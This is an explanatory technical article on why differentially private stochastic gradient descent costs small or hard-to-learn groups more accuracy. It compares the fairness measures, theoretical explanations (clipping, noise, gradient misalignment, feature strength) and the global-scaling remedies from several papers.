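# Reducing unequal accuracy losses in differentially private training: methods, guarantees and limits

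## How differentially private training works and how its unequal effects are measured

Machine learning models can retain details of their training examples, and attackers can sometimes extract those details from the finished model. Differential privacy, the most widely accepted formal defence, guarantees mathematically that a computation such as training a model would produce nearly the same distribution of outputs if any one record were removed from the data. Developers of neural networks usually obtain this guarantee with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits how much each training example can change the model and adds random noise.

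This protection reduces accuracy, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that the loss is largest for groups that are small or hard to learn. The US standards agency NIST lists systemic bias as a hazard in its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, because noise has a bigger impact on small groups. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), traces the effect to differences in the groups' features, gradient clipping and imbalance in the data. Researchers have proposed many remedies, but whether one works depends a good deal on what its designers chose to measure.

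### The guarantee

Call two datasets neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

In differentially private training, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small additive term δ, so someone who sees only the trained model will have trouble telling whether a particular record was in the training set.

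Smaller ε means stronger protection. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. According to *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. Most of the experiments on unequal accuracy use values between about 2 and 9, which give a fairly loose formal guarantee. The usual advice for δ is to set it far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of exposure, so this keeps the expected number of exposed records, δn, well under one.

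The guarantee covers a record, which need not be a person. If one user contributes 20 training examples and the model has ε = 2 per example, this implies only a weaker guarantee of ε = 40 for the user as a whole.

Differentially private computations compose, which means that running several of them on the same data is still private, with a larger total ε and δ. Processing a private output afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. A training algorithm can therefore be private as a whole if each of its steps uses the data only through a private computation.

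### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes how to change the parameters to reduce the model's average error on that batch, and moves them slightly in that direction. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave the private version its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*.

1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q.
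2. For each example i in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ, the change to the parameters that this single example calls for.
3. Clip it. If gᵢ is longer than the clipping bound C, shorten it to length C and keep its direction; otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier.
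5. Divide by the expected batch size qN and update the parameters θ with learning rate η:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{qN}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

Without clipping, an example's gradient could be arbitrarily long, and no finite amount of noise could be guaranteed to hide the example's presence. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, while a gradient of length 12 is scaled down to length 1. The noise can be larger than the sum of the clipped gradients. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a digit classifier with about 431,000 parameters, σ = 0.8 and C = 1. At those settings, the noise vector has a length of about 525, while the 256 clipped gradients in a batch add up to a length of at most 256. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and tends to cancel out, while the gradients continue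 to point in related directions.

Each training step adds to the privacy loss. A calculation called the privacy accountant totals this loss and gives the final ε for a chosen δ, using the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps. The clipping bound does not affect ε because the noise grows in proportion to it.

The reported ε depends heavily on the accounting method. For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the best general formula available to Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their moments accountant, which follows the distribution of the privacy loss more closely, gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run. The reported ε is an upper bound on the leakage, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the model.

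### Groups, classes and datasets

Fairness research divides people by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, and compares how a model treats the resulting groups. An example's group label records which group it belongs to, while its class label is what the model has to predict. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, work in a common setting where the training algorithm sees the group labels but the finished model does not. Other methods never use group labels in training, which is an advantage where the law forbids collecting them. Measuring the gap between groups still requires group labels for a test set.

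In several well-known experiments, the "groups" are the classes the model predicts, not groups of people. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) allows the group label to be an input feature, a separate record or the class label itself, and uses the class label for one of its datasets. Results for such groups show what happens to a rare class, but they are weaker evidence about a minority whose members are spread across all the classes.

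Four datasets recur in these experiments, and the versions used by Esipova and colleagues are typical. For unbalanced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, experimenters cut the training images of the digit 8 to about 500, keep about 6,000 of each other digit, and compare accuracy on 8 with accuracy on 2. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The model predicts whether the face is male or female, and the "protected" group is people wearing eyeglasses, who make up 12% of the male images and 2% of the female ones. Adult contains about 45,000 census records. The model predicts whether income exceeds $50,000, and sex is the protected attribute. Dutch contains 60,420 records from the 2001 census of the Netherlands, split almost evenly by sex, and the model predicts whether an occupation is high-level or low-level.

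Eyeglasses are a convenient stand-in for a sensitive trait because they are easy to verify and faces with eyeglasses are harder to classify. But wearing eyeglasses is not really a sensitive trait, and only two of the four datasets, the censuses, allow comparisons between groups recognised in discrimination law.

### The measures

The most direct measure of what privacy does to a group is its privacy cost. Write θ* for the non-private model, θ̃ for the private one and D_k for the data of group k. Then

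$$\pi_k=\mathrm{acc}(\theta^*;D_k)-\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{acc}(\tilde\theta;D_k)],$$

where the expectation averages over the randomness of private training. In practice experimenters average a handful of runs. The privacy cost gap between groups a and b is |π_a − π_b|. On CelebA, Esipova and colleagues measured 95.8% accuracy without eyeglasses and 89.7% with them for the non-private model, against 86.5% and 74.0% under DP-SGD at ε = 2.49. The privacy costs are 9.3 and 15.7 percentage points, and the gap is 6.4.

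Excessive risk makes the same comparison with the loss function, the quantity that training minimises:

$$R_k=\mathbb E\,[\mathcal L(\tilde\theta;D_k)]-\mathcal L(\theta^*;D_k).$$

The excessive risk gap between groups a and b is |R_a − R_b|. Theorists prefer excessive risk to accuracy as a measure because it is based on the loss, which is smooth, unlike accuracy. They can therefore work out how a single clipped and noisy training step changes it. On CelebA, the excessive risk was 0.49 for images of people without eyeglasses and 1.10 for images of people with them.

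Other measures assess a single model on its own. Accuracy parity holds when a model is equally accurate on every group. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) describes the other usual measures, of which demographic parity and equalized odds recur most. Demographic parity requires the model to give the positive prediction equally often in each group. On Adult, it would have to predict a high income for the same share of women as of men. Equalized odds requires each group to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. On Adult, the model would have to miss the same share of high earners among women as among men, and wrongly predict a high income for the same share of low earners. Neither measure makes sense for the unbalanced MNIST, where the groups are the classes. In practice, a model can do worse on one measure while staying the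 same on another.

Worst-group accuracy is simply the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(\theta)=\min_k\ \mathrm{acc}(\theta;D_k).$$

It differs from everything above in one useful respect, which a made-up example brings out. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Accuracy difference | Privacy cost gap | Worst-group accuracy |
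|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 95 | 85 | 10 | – | 85 |
| Private, version 1 | 92 | 76 | 16 | 6 | 76 |
| Private, version 2 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

Version 2 has a privacy cost gap of zero because privacy lowers each group's accuracy by exactly 25 points. Yet every member of both groups would be better off with version 1, and only the last column shows this. A gap can close because the worse-off group gained accuracy or because everyone lost it, so the gap means very little without the underlying accuracies.

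One DP-SGD model that Demelius and colleagues trained on Adult had a difference of zero on both demographic parity and equalized odds because it predicted the lower income for everyone. In their data, 31% of men and 12% of women earn more than $50,000, so that prediction is correct for 69% of men and 88% of women, a 19-point difference in accuracy.

The DP-SGD baseline of Esipova and colleagues on Adult scored 69.9% on men and 88.5% on women, compared with 80.5% and 92.2% for the non-private model. This is a privacy cost gap of 6.9 points, to the disadvantage of men. But the baseline also looks very much like a model that learned little beyond the base rate, so a remedy that beats it may owe much of its success to learning the task at all.

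### Two different aims

Papers on this subject have one of two goals, and they do not always make clear which. One is to make the private model no less fair than its non-private counterpart. Privacy cost, excessive risk and their gaps suit this goal because they compare the two models. The other is to make the private model fair regardless of how fair the non-private model was. Accuracy parity, demographic parity, equalized odds and worst-group accuracy suit this goal because they evaluate a single model.

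Equalising the accuracy lost to privacy can still leave a large accuracy gap between groups. The non-private Adult model is 80.5% accurate on men and 92.2% on women. A private model that matched it exactly would lose no accuracy to privacy in either group, but would still be 11.7 points less accurate on men. Esipova and colleagues write that their method stops privacy from making unfairness worse but cannot cure bias in the data or the modelling, and that users should check the resulting model's fairness separately. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues criticise the earlier remedies in general for this limitation, and aim instead for the highest worst-group accuracy they can get.

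The goals can even conflict. The privacy cost gap is the absolute change in the accuracy difference between two groups, so it rises whether that difference grows or shrinks. Suppose the non-private model scores 95% and 85%, and a private method produces 90% and 88%. The groups are now nearly equal, and the worse-off one has gained 3 points. But the privacy costs are 5 and −3, so the gap is 8, which is larger than the gap for version 1 in the table. Minimising the gap alone would therefore mean rejecting this model in favour of version 1, even though version 1 left the weaker group at 76%.

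The narrower goal still has some merit because it isolates the harm that the privacy mechanism itself causes, which is a cleaner scientific question. Also, an organisation that already has an acceptable model may only need to know that adding privacy will not make it unacceptable.

### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the accuracy parity of models trained with and without DP-SGD on a range of tasks. They aimed for ε below 10, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

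Two of the tasks in "Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" used photographs of faces. The gender classifier was trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training lowered its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The age classifier was trained on 60,000 images and examined on 72 subgroups combining age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller subgroups, and accuracy dropped most on the classes where the non-private model was already weak, a pattern the paper calls "the poor get poorer".

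The third task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At both ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly but lost far more accuracy on the African-American English tweets than the non-private model did. The fourth task was to classify species in 60,000 nature photographs. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the non-private one on the common classes but did much worse on the rarer ones. Class size did not fully explain this gap, because reptiles were fairly rare in the training data and both models classified them well.

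The last of the large tasks was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with training spread across 80,000 users and a privacy guarantee looser than ε = 10. The results were more mixed than on the earlier tasks. Compared with the non-private model, the private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for those with large vocabularies, and much better for those with very small ones, apparently because it tended to predict the most common words.

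The clearest results come from an MNIST experiment in which the digit 8 was cut from 5,851 training examples to 500. Private training at ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy on the 8 from 97% to 77%, but on the well-represented 2 only from 99% to 98%. Training for longer did not close this 19-point gap between the two losses. With only 50 examples of the 8, the private model could not learn the digit at ε below 10.

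Some of this evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The face test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions as the training set, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces. The 500 darker-skinned training images also all came from a different collection than the lighter-skinned ones. In the tweet experiment, the private models trained so slowly that the experimenters gave 90% of the tweets an emoji specific to their sentiment and dialect. The private models may therefore have failed to learn a pair of rare emoji more than a dialect. The paper also acknowledges that its stated values of ε are slightly too low.

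There is little reason to doubt the effect, since it appeared across very different data and models and later experiments found it again, but its size varied between experiments. Esipova and colleagues ran nearly the same MNIST test, with the same clipping bound, noise multiplier, batch size and number of passes through the data, which gave ε = 5.90. Their model scored 84.3% on the digit 8 without privacy and 26.3% with it, a loss of 58 points, compared with the 20 points Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found. They used a smaller network and a lower learning rate, and even their non-private model scored well below the earlier 97%, so both of their models had probably not finished learning the rare digit.

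## Why private training costs some groups more

Clipping can remove nearly all of a small group's influence on a training step. In a made-up batch of 100 examples, 90 majority examples each have the gradient (1, 0), and 10 minority examples each have the gradient (0, 10). The two groups need changes to different parameters, and the minority needs a larger change because the model still fits it badly. The average gradient is (0.9, 1.0), so a step without clipping changes both parameters by about the same amount.

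A clipping bound of 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but shrinks each minority gradient from (0, 10) to (0, 1). The average becomes (0.9, 0.1), which points about 6 degrees away from the majority's gradient. Clipping has therefore removed most of the minority's contribution to the update before any noise is added, even though the same rule applies to every example.

Most explanations of the unequal losses under DP-SGD draw on some part of this account. They differ on whether the cause is the small number of minority examples, the length of their gradients, the change in direction from 48 degrees to 6, or the noise added afterwards.

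### Clipping and noise in a single step

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, calculated how one step of DP-SGD changes a group's loss compared with one step of ordinary training. They approximated the loss near the current parameters by its slope and curvature, then averaged over the random batches and the noise. Group a's expected loss after a private step is its expected loss after an ordinary step plus two terms:

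$$R_a^{\text{clip}}=\eta\,\langle g_a,\;g-\bar g\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb E[\bar g_B^{\top}H_a\,\bar g_B]-\mathbb E[g_B^{\top}H_a\,g_B]\Big)$$

$$R_a^{\text{noise}}=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,C^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$$

Here η is the learning rate, C the clipping bound and σ the noise multiplier. g_a is the average gradient of group a, and g is the average gradient over all the data. A bar means the average is taken after clipping, and the subscript B means it is taken over one random batch. Angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. H_a is the Hessian of group a's loss, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

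The first part of the clipping term measures lost progress. An ordinary step reduces the group's loss at the rate ⟨g_a, g⟩, and a clipped step at the rate ⟨g_a, ḡ⟩. In the example, clipping lowers the minority's rate from 10 to 1, while the majority's stays at 0.9. To first order, clipping therefore reduces the minority's progress by 9η per step and doesn't affect the majority's. The second part of the term corrects for curvature, and Tran and colleagues found that it rarely mattered much.

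The noise has a mean of zero, so its first-order effects on a group's loss cancel on average, but its effects through curvature do not. If a group's loss is at a minimum, a random push in any direction raises it, and higher curvature makes the rise steeper. The Hessian trace Tr(H_a), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all the parameters. The same noise therefore raises the loss more, on average, for a group with a larger trace.

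The derivation adds noise of standard deviation σC to the batch average, whereas DP-SGD adds it to the sum and then divides by the batch size. For a batch of 256, that division makes the noise term 256², or 65,536, times smaller. This reduction is the same for every group, so it doesn't change which group suffers more from noise, but it does make noise matter less relative to clipping.

Tran and colleagues also traced both terms back to the data. In a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities, the length of an example's gradient is its prediction error times the length of its input vector x. The trace of its Hessian is

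$$\Big(1-\sum_k f_k^2\Big)\,\|x\|^2,$$

where f_k is the predicted probability of class k. With two classes, the bracket equals 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. Noise should therefore do most harm to examples close to the decision boundary and to examples with long input vectors. The same correlations appeared in a small neural network that they trained on bank telemarketing data.

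Noise can produce unequal losses even without clipping. In a simpler method called output perturbation, the developer trains an ordinary model and adds noise once to the finished parameters. A group's excessive risk is roughly half the noise variance times the group's Hessian trace. Tran and colleagues tested this with private logistic regression on two datasets, averaging 100 runs for each measurement, and groups with larger traces tended to lose more. They later added penalties for the harm from clipping and noise to the training loss.

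### Length and direction

Clipping can change both the length and the direction of the average gradient. Esipova and colleagues argue that the change of direction, which they call gradient misalignment, is the main cause of unequal accuracy losses. If a step is only too short, it still points in a direction that reduces the training loss, and a higher learning rate can make up for its length. Changing the learning rate can't correct a wrong direction, and the errors accumulate if clipping repeatedly turns steps away from the direction that would reduce the same group's loss.

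To separate the two errors, take the unclipped batch gradient and shorten it to the length of the clipped one, keeping its direction:

$$s_B=\frac{\|\bar g_B\|}{\|g_B\|}\,g_B .$$

Going from g_B to s_B changes only the length, and going from s_B to ḡ_B changes only the direction. The clipping term then splits into

$$R_a^{\text{mag}}=\eta\,\langle g_a,\mathbb E[g_B-s_B]\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\mathbb E\big[s_B^{\top}H_a s_B-g_B^{\top}H_a g_B\big]$$

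$$R_a^{\text{dir}}=\eta\,\langle g_a,\mathbb E[s_B-\bar g_B]\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\mathbb E\big[\bar g_B^{\top}H_a\bar g_B-s_B^{\top}H_a s_B\big].$$

In the example, s_B is about (0.61, 0.67). To first order, the minority loses 3.3η to the shorter step and 5.7η to the change of direction. The majority loses 0.3η to the shorter step but gains the same amount from the change of direction, because the update now points almost exactly in the direction that most reduces the majority's loss.

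These shares depend on the order of the calculation, as Esipova and colleagues acknowledge. If one turns the gradient first and then shortens it, direction accounts for 8.5η of the minority's 9η and length for 0.5η. Direction has the larger share in both orders, but that share is 64% when the gradient is shortened first and 95% when it is turned first, so the split does not measure exactly how much harm misalignment does.

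Esipova and colleagues also derived a condition under which group a must suffer more from misalignment than group b:

$$\mathbb E\big[\|\bar g_B\|(\cos\theta_a-\cos\bar\theta_a)\big]>\frac{\|g_b\|}{\|g_a\|}\,\mathbb E\big[\|\bar g_B\|(\cos\theta_b-\cos\bar\theta_b)\big]+\frac{\mathbb E[\|\bar g_B\|^2]}{\|g_a\|}.$$

The angle between group a's gradient and the batch gradient is θ_a before clipping and θ̄_a after. The difference of cosines is therefore positive when clipping turns the update away from the group's gradient. In the example, clipping widens the minority's angle from 42 degrees to 84 and narrows the majority's from 48 to 6. The left side of the condition is 0.57 and the right side is 0.05, so the condition correctly identifies the minority as the group that suffers more.

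An earlier condition from Tran and colleagues uses only the lengths of the gradients and the groups' shares of the data, p_a and p_b. Clipping must cost group a more than group b whenever

$$\|g_a\|\Big(p_a-\frac{p_a^2}{2}\Big)\ge\frac52\,C+\|g_b\|\Big(1+p_b+\frac{p_b^2}{2}\Big).$$

In the example, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 4.8, so the condition is not met even though the minority has lost nine-tenths of its progress. The minority's gradients would need a length of about 51 to meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can miss cases like this, and it is too loose to be of much use here. Esipova and colleagues found the same weakness on the Adult census data, where the bound behind this condition was negative at every step they checked even though clipping was hurting one group more. Their own bound stayed close to the true difference in direction error.

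The proofs of both conditions assume that the loss is convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, including the network Esipova and colleagues used on Adult. The close match there suggests that their condition can work without convexity, but the proof does not cover that case.

### From one step to a finished model

Each of these formulas describes a single training step, but the final model is the result of thousands. Each calculation starts from the parameters the private run has reached, which differ from those a non-private run would have reached by then. Adding up the terms over all the steps therefore does not give the excessive risk of the final model.

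Esipova and colleagues trained two models to completion on an unbalanced version of the MNIST digits, without adding noise. The first model's steps had the direction of the original gradient and the length of the clipped one, so they had only magnitude error. This model reached 93.5% accuracy on the rare digit 8 and 99.0% on the common digit 2. The second model's steps had the original length and the clipped direction, so they had only direction error. It reached 84.1% on the 8 and 96.8% on the 2. Direction error therefore reduced accuracy more than magnitude error did on both digits, and the gap was more than four times as large for the 8.

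This is the most direct evidence for misalignment, but it comes from one dataset, on which the groups are digits, and there is no control model trained without either error. The non-private model in the paper's main MNIST experiment cannot serve as that control. It scored only 84.3% on the digit 8, far below the model with magnitude error alone, so the settings must have differed. The test therefore ranks the two errors without showing how much either one reduces accuracy.

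The second model also took longer steps than a model with ordinary clipping. In the two-group example, its steps would move the majority's parameter by 1.34 times the learning rate, compared with 0.9 with ordinary clipping, so overshooting may have caused some of the damage. Global scaling, which multiplies all gradients by the same factor, reduced the unequal losses on the other three datasets. This is indirect evidence for misalignment.

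An earlier experiment makes it harder to attribute the accuracy loss to gradient direction alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their MNIST model with clipping but no noise, and then with noise but no clipping. Each version reached 93% accuracy on the rare digit 8, compared with 97% for the ordinary model and 77% for the model with both. Training with clipping alone included all the misalignment that clipping caused, yet accuracy fell by only 4 points, compared with 20 when noise was also added.

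Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that a model can still learn the rare digit when DP-SGD's clipping or noise is used alone. The digit's unclipped gradients are long enough to stand out from the noise, and its clipped gradients can still adjust parts of the model that the other digits do not use if no noise is added. When both are used, the gradients are too short to overcome the noise. This explanation is a conjecture, but judging by the numbers, clipping and noise seem to reinforce each other over a training run. A sum of separate terms for a single step cannot capture that effect.

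It also casts some doubt on Esipova and colleagues' argument that noise matters less because it adds no bias and tends to cancel out. Noise does cancel in the average update, but the curvature term remains, and clipping leaves a small group with less signal to offset that term.

### Small groups and long gradients

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov originally attributed the unequal accuracy loss mainly to group size. When the training data had 500 images of the digit 8, a batch of 256 contained two or three of them, so the model depended heavily on those few gradients to learn the digit. In ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8 started at a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. After 10 passes through the data, all of them were below 1. Under DP-SGD, the average gradient for the 8 rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes. For the common digits, it fell from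 23 to 11.

These gradient lengths suggest a feedback loop. The model learns the common digits first, while gradients for the rare digit are still long. Clipping shortens those gradients the most, so the model improves little on the rare digit, and the gradients for that digit stay long.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, however. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found the opposite pattern in census data. These were their results with logistic regression, in percent:

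| Dataset and group | Records | Non-private accuracy | Private accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 68.7 | 7.4 |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 2.8 |
| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 15.3 |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 4.7 |

Men lost more accuracy than women on the Adult dataset, where they outnumber women two to one, and on the Dutch dataset, where the groups are almost equal in size. On Dutch, the non-private model had been more accurate for men. Men had larger average gradients under DP-SGD on both datasets. Xu and colleagues concluded that large gradients directly cause the unequal losses, and that small group size is one of several things that can produce large gradients.

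They supported this with a bound on the error in a group's average gradient within one batch. If group k has b_k examples in the batch, and the noise follows a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian one, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{1}{b_k}\cdot\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\;+\;\frac{1}{b_k}\sum_{i\in k}\max(0,\;|g_i|-C).$$

The first part comes from noise and grows as the group shrinks. The second is the average length that clipping removes. In the two-group example, clipping shortens each minority gradient by 9 and leaves the majority's gradients unchanged. The noise part is nine times as large for the minority because the minority has a ninth as many examples. A group can therefore suffer because it is small, because its gradients are long, or for both reasons.

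The Adult counterexample is weaker than it looks, because this private model, like the Adult baseline of Esipova and colleagues, had probably learned to do little more than predict the lower income for everyone. Such a model gets every high earner wrong, so men would lose more accuracy simply because a larger share of them are high earners. On that reading, the underrepresented group is high earners of both sexes, and group size still matters when groups are defined by income class as well as sex.

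The Dutch dataset is the better counterexample, because its groups are balanced and the private model did not collapse in this obvious way. Esipova and colleagues also found a larger loss for men on Dutch, but it was only 3.8 points, compared with 0.4 for women, and men were already the worse-served group in their non-private model. The evidence that group size is not the only cause is therefore stronger than the evidence that privacy can hurt the better-served group more.

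Long gradients and high loss are correlated, but this does not show that long gradients cause the loss. An example's gradient is long partly because the model predicts it badly, so a group with high loss will usually have long gradients whatever the reason for the loss. Misalignment partly explains how long gradients do damage, because clipping them turns the update towards other groups. If every gradient were long and clipping shortened them all by the same factor, the average would keep its direction.

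*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) also lists "confusable" groups, whose features closely resemble those of another group, alongside minorities as likely to be harmed. The two-group example shows how this could happen if each minority gradient is changed to (−6, 8), which still has a length of 10 but partly opposes the majority's. An ordinary step reduces the minority's loss at a rate of 4.6. After clipping, the average gradient is (0.84, 0.08), and the step increases the minority's loss at a rate of 4.4, whereas in the original example clipping only slowed the minority's learning.

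### Weak features in a two-layer network

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Ruichen Xu and Kexin Chen analysed a whole training run without assuming convexity, but they used a very simple model and artificial data. Each input has two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, such as the stroke of a digit, and the other contains random background noise. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, which define a majority and a minority within the class. A small convolutional network with one trained layer has to learn all four features.

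Their main quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio F = ‖u‖/σₙ, where ‖u‖ is the length of the feature vector and σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each update. For a group with a share γ of the training data, they proved that with high probability the test loss after T steps is at most

$$e^{-\Omega\left(\Lambda\gamma\|u\|^2T/m\right)}\mathcal L_0\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\gamma\Lambda}\right)\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{m}{\Lambda\gamma F}\right).$$

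𝓛₀ is the initial loss, n is the number of training examples and m is the number of neurons per class. The symbols O and Ω hide constant factors. The clipping factor is Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σₚ√d), where σₚ is the standard deviation of the background noise and d is the number of values in a patch. A smaller Λ means heavier clipping.

The first term is the error that training has not yet removed. It shrinks with every step, but more slowly for groups that are rare, have weak features or are heavily clipped. The second is the error from having limited data, and it halves when the dataset quadruples. The third comes from the privacy noise and does not disappear with more data unless the noise itself falls. For a fixed privacy guarantee, σₙ must grow with the square root of T, so longer training reduces the first term but increases the third.

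Group size, clipping and feature strength all appear in this bound, which makes it the most complete of the explanations. Halving a group's share doubles both the second and the third terms. The effect of feature strength is less simple, because a longer feature raises F but also leads to heavier clipping. Substituting the definitions makes the third term proportional to

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_n}{C\,\gamma}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_p\sqrt d}{\|u\|}\right).$$

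Feature strength therefore matters a lot when the feature and the background noise are comparable in length, and hardly at all when the feature is much longer. In Xu and Chen's synthetic experiment, the most favoured group had a feature of length 4 and 44% of the data, while the least favoured had a feature of length 0.5 and 11%. With σₚ = 0.2 and d = 100, this expression is about 13 times as large for the least favoured group. The group's smaller size contributes a factor of 4, and its weaker feature a factor of 3.3.

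Tran and colleagues reach a different conclusion about long inputs. In their analysis, longer input vectors produce longer gradients and larger Hessian traces, so a group with long inputs should lose more accuracy. In the two-layer analysis, extra length hurts the group if it comes from the background but helps if it comes from the feature, despite the heavier clipping.

The theorem assumes that features are at right angles to one another, that each batch contains a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, and that features are strong relative to both kinds of noise. It also gives an upper bound, and a higher upper bound on one group's loss does not prove that its loss is higher. A companion lower bound on the expected loss also contains a privacy term that rises for small groups and weak features, but the clipping factor does not appear in it. The case that group size and feature strength matter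 is therefore stronger than the case that clipping does.

The experiments support the theory only in part. On the synthetic data, the gaps between groups widened as Xu and Chen increased the privacy noise, as the theory predicts. They also trained private models on MNIST at ε = 3, varying the number of images of the digit 5 and using 3,000 of every other digit. Accuracy on the 5 was 97% with 3,000 images, 96% with 1,000, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. To weaken the features, they shrank the images inside a wider border. At the largest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A vision transformer, a newer kind of network, lost only 2 points on MNIST under the same treatment.

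Neither MNIST test included a non-private model for comparison. Fewer examples and smaller digits make the task harder even without privacy, so it is unclear how much of each drop the privacy noise caused. The 93% accuracy with 500 images is well above the 77% that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured for the digit 8 under a looser guarantee. The gap may come partly from the different digits and networks and the milder imbalance (6 to 1 instead of 12 to 1), but Xu and Chen also used a clipping bound ten times smaller and tried several learning rates.

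## Scaling all gradients by the same factor

Multiplying every gradient by the same factor, instead of shortening only the long ones, would shrink the average gradient but keep its direction. Two variants of DP-SGD, DPSGD-Global and DPSGD-Global-Adapt, do this for most gradients without using group labels.

Privacy limits the choice of factor, because no gradient may be longer than C when the algorithm adds noise. If no gradient could be longer than some length Z, multiplying them all by C/Z would bring them within C, and the usual noise would be enough. But nobody knows such a Z in advance, and setting it to the length of the longest gradient in a batch would reveal something about the example that gradient came from. Each variant therefore sets Z without directly inspecting the longest gradient, and needs a rule for gradients longer than Z.

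### DPSGD-Global: discarding the longest gradients

Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, proposed the simpler variant as a way to make private training converge better. The developer fixes Z in advance, and the algorithm drops any gradient that is longer:

$$\bar g_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C}{Z}\,g_i & \text{if } \|g_i\|\le Z\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \|g_i\|>Z.\end{cases}$$

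The remaining steps are those of DP-SGD. Because no rescaled gradient is longer than C, Bu and colleagues proved that the privacy guarantee is the same as for DP-SGD with the same noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps. They also tested an attack that tries to guess which images were in a model's training set. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.648 against DPSGD-Global, 0.644 against DP-SGD and 0.717 against a model trained without privacy.

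In the earlier example of 90 majority gradients of (1, 0) and 10 minority gradients of (0, 10), the unclipped average is (0.9, 1.0) and C is 1. With Z = 10, DPSGD-Global multiplies every gradient by 0.1, and the average is (0.09, 0.1), which has the same direction as the unclipped average. With Z = 5, it discards all ten minority gradients and the average is (0.18, 0). The minority then has no influence, which is worse than under DP-SGD. Because the model can't learn from discarded examples, their gradients will probably stay long and the algorithm will keep discarding them.

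Bu and colleagues studied the overall training loss, which for very small steps falls at the rate ⟨g, ḡ⟩, the inner product of the true average gradient and the clipped one. Ordinary clipping can make this rate negative. Suppose the minority gradients were (−10, 0). The average would be (−0.1, 0) before clipping and (0.8, 0) after, so the clipped step would increase the loss. With a common factor, ḡ equals (C/Z)g and the rate is (C/Z)‖g‖², which is never negative.

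They proved a stronger result using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how learning from one example changes the predictions for the others. If every gradient is shorter than Z, the loss falls steadily to zero. The proof assumes each step uses the whole dataset, the loss is convex in the model's predictions, and the kernel stays positive definite, which roughly means the model can adjust its prediction for each example separately. If Z is so small that the algorithm discards some gradients, the guarantee no longer holds.

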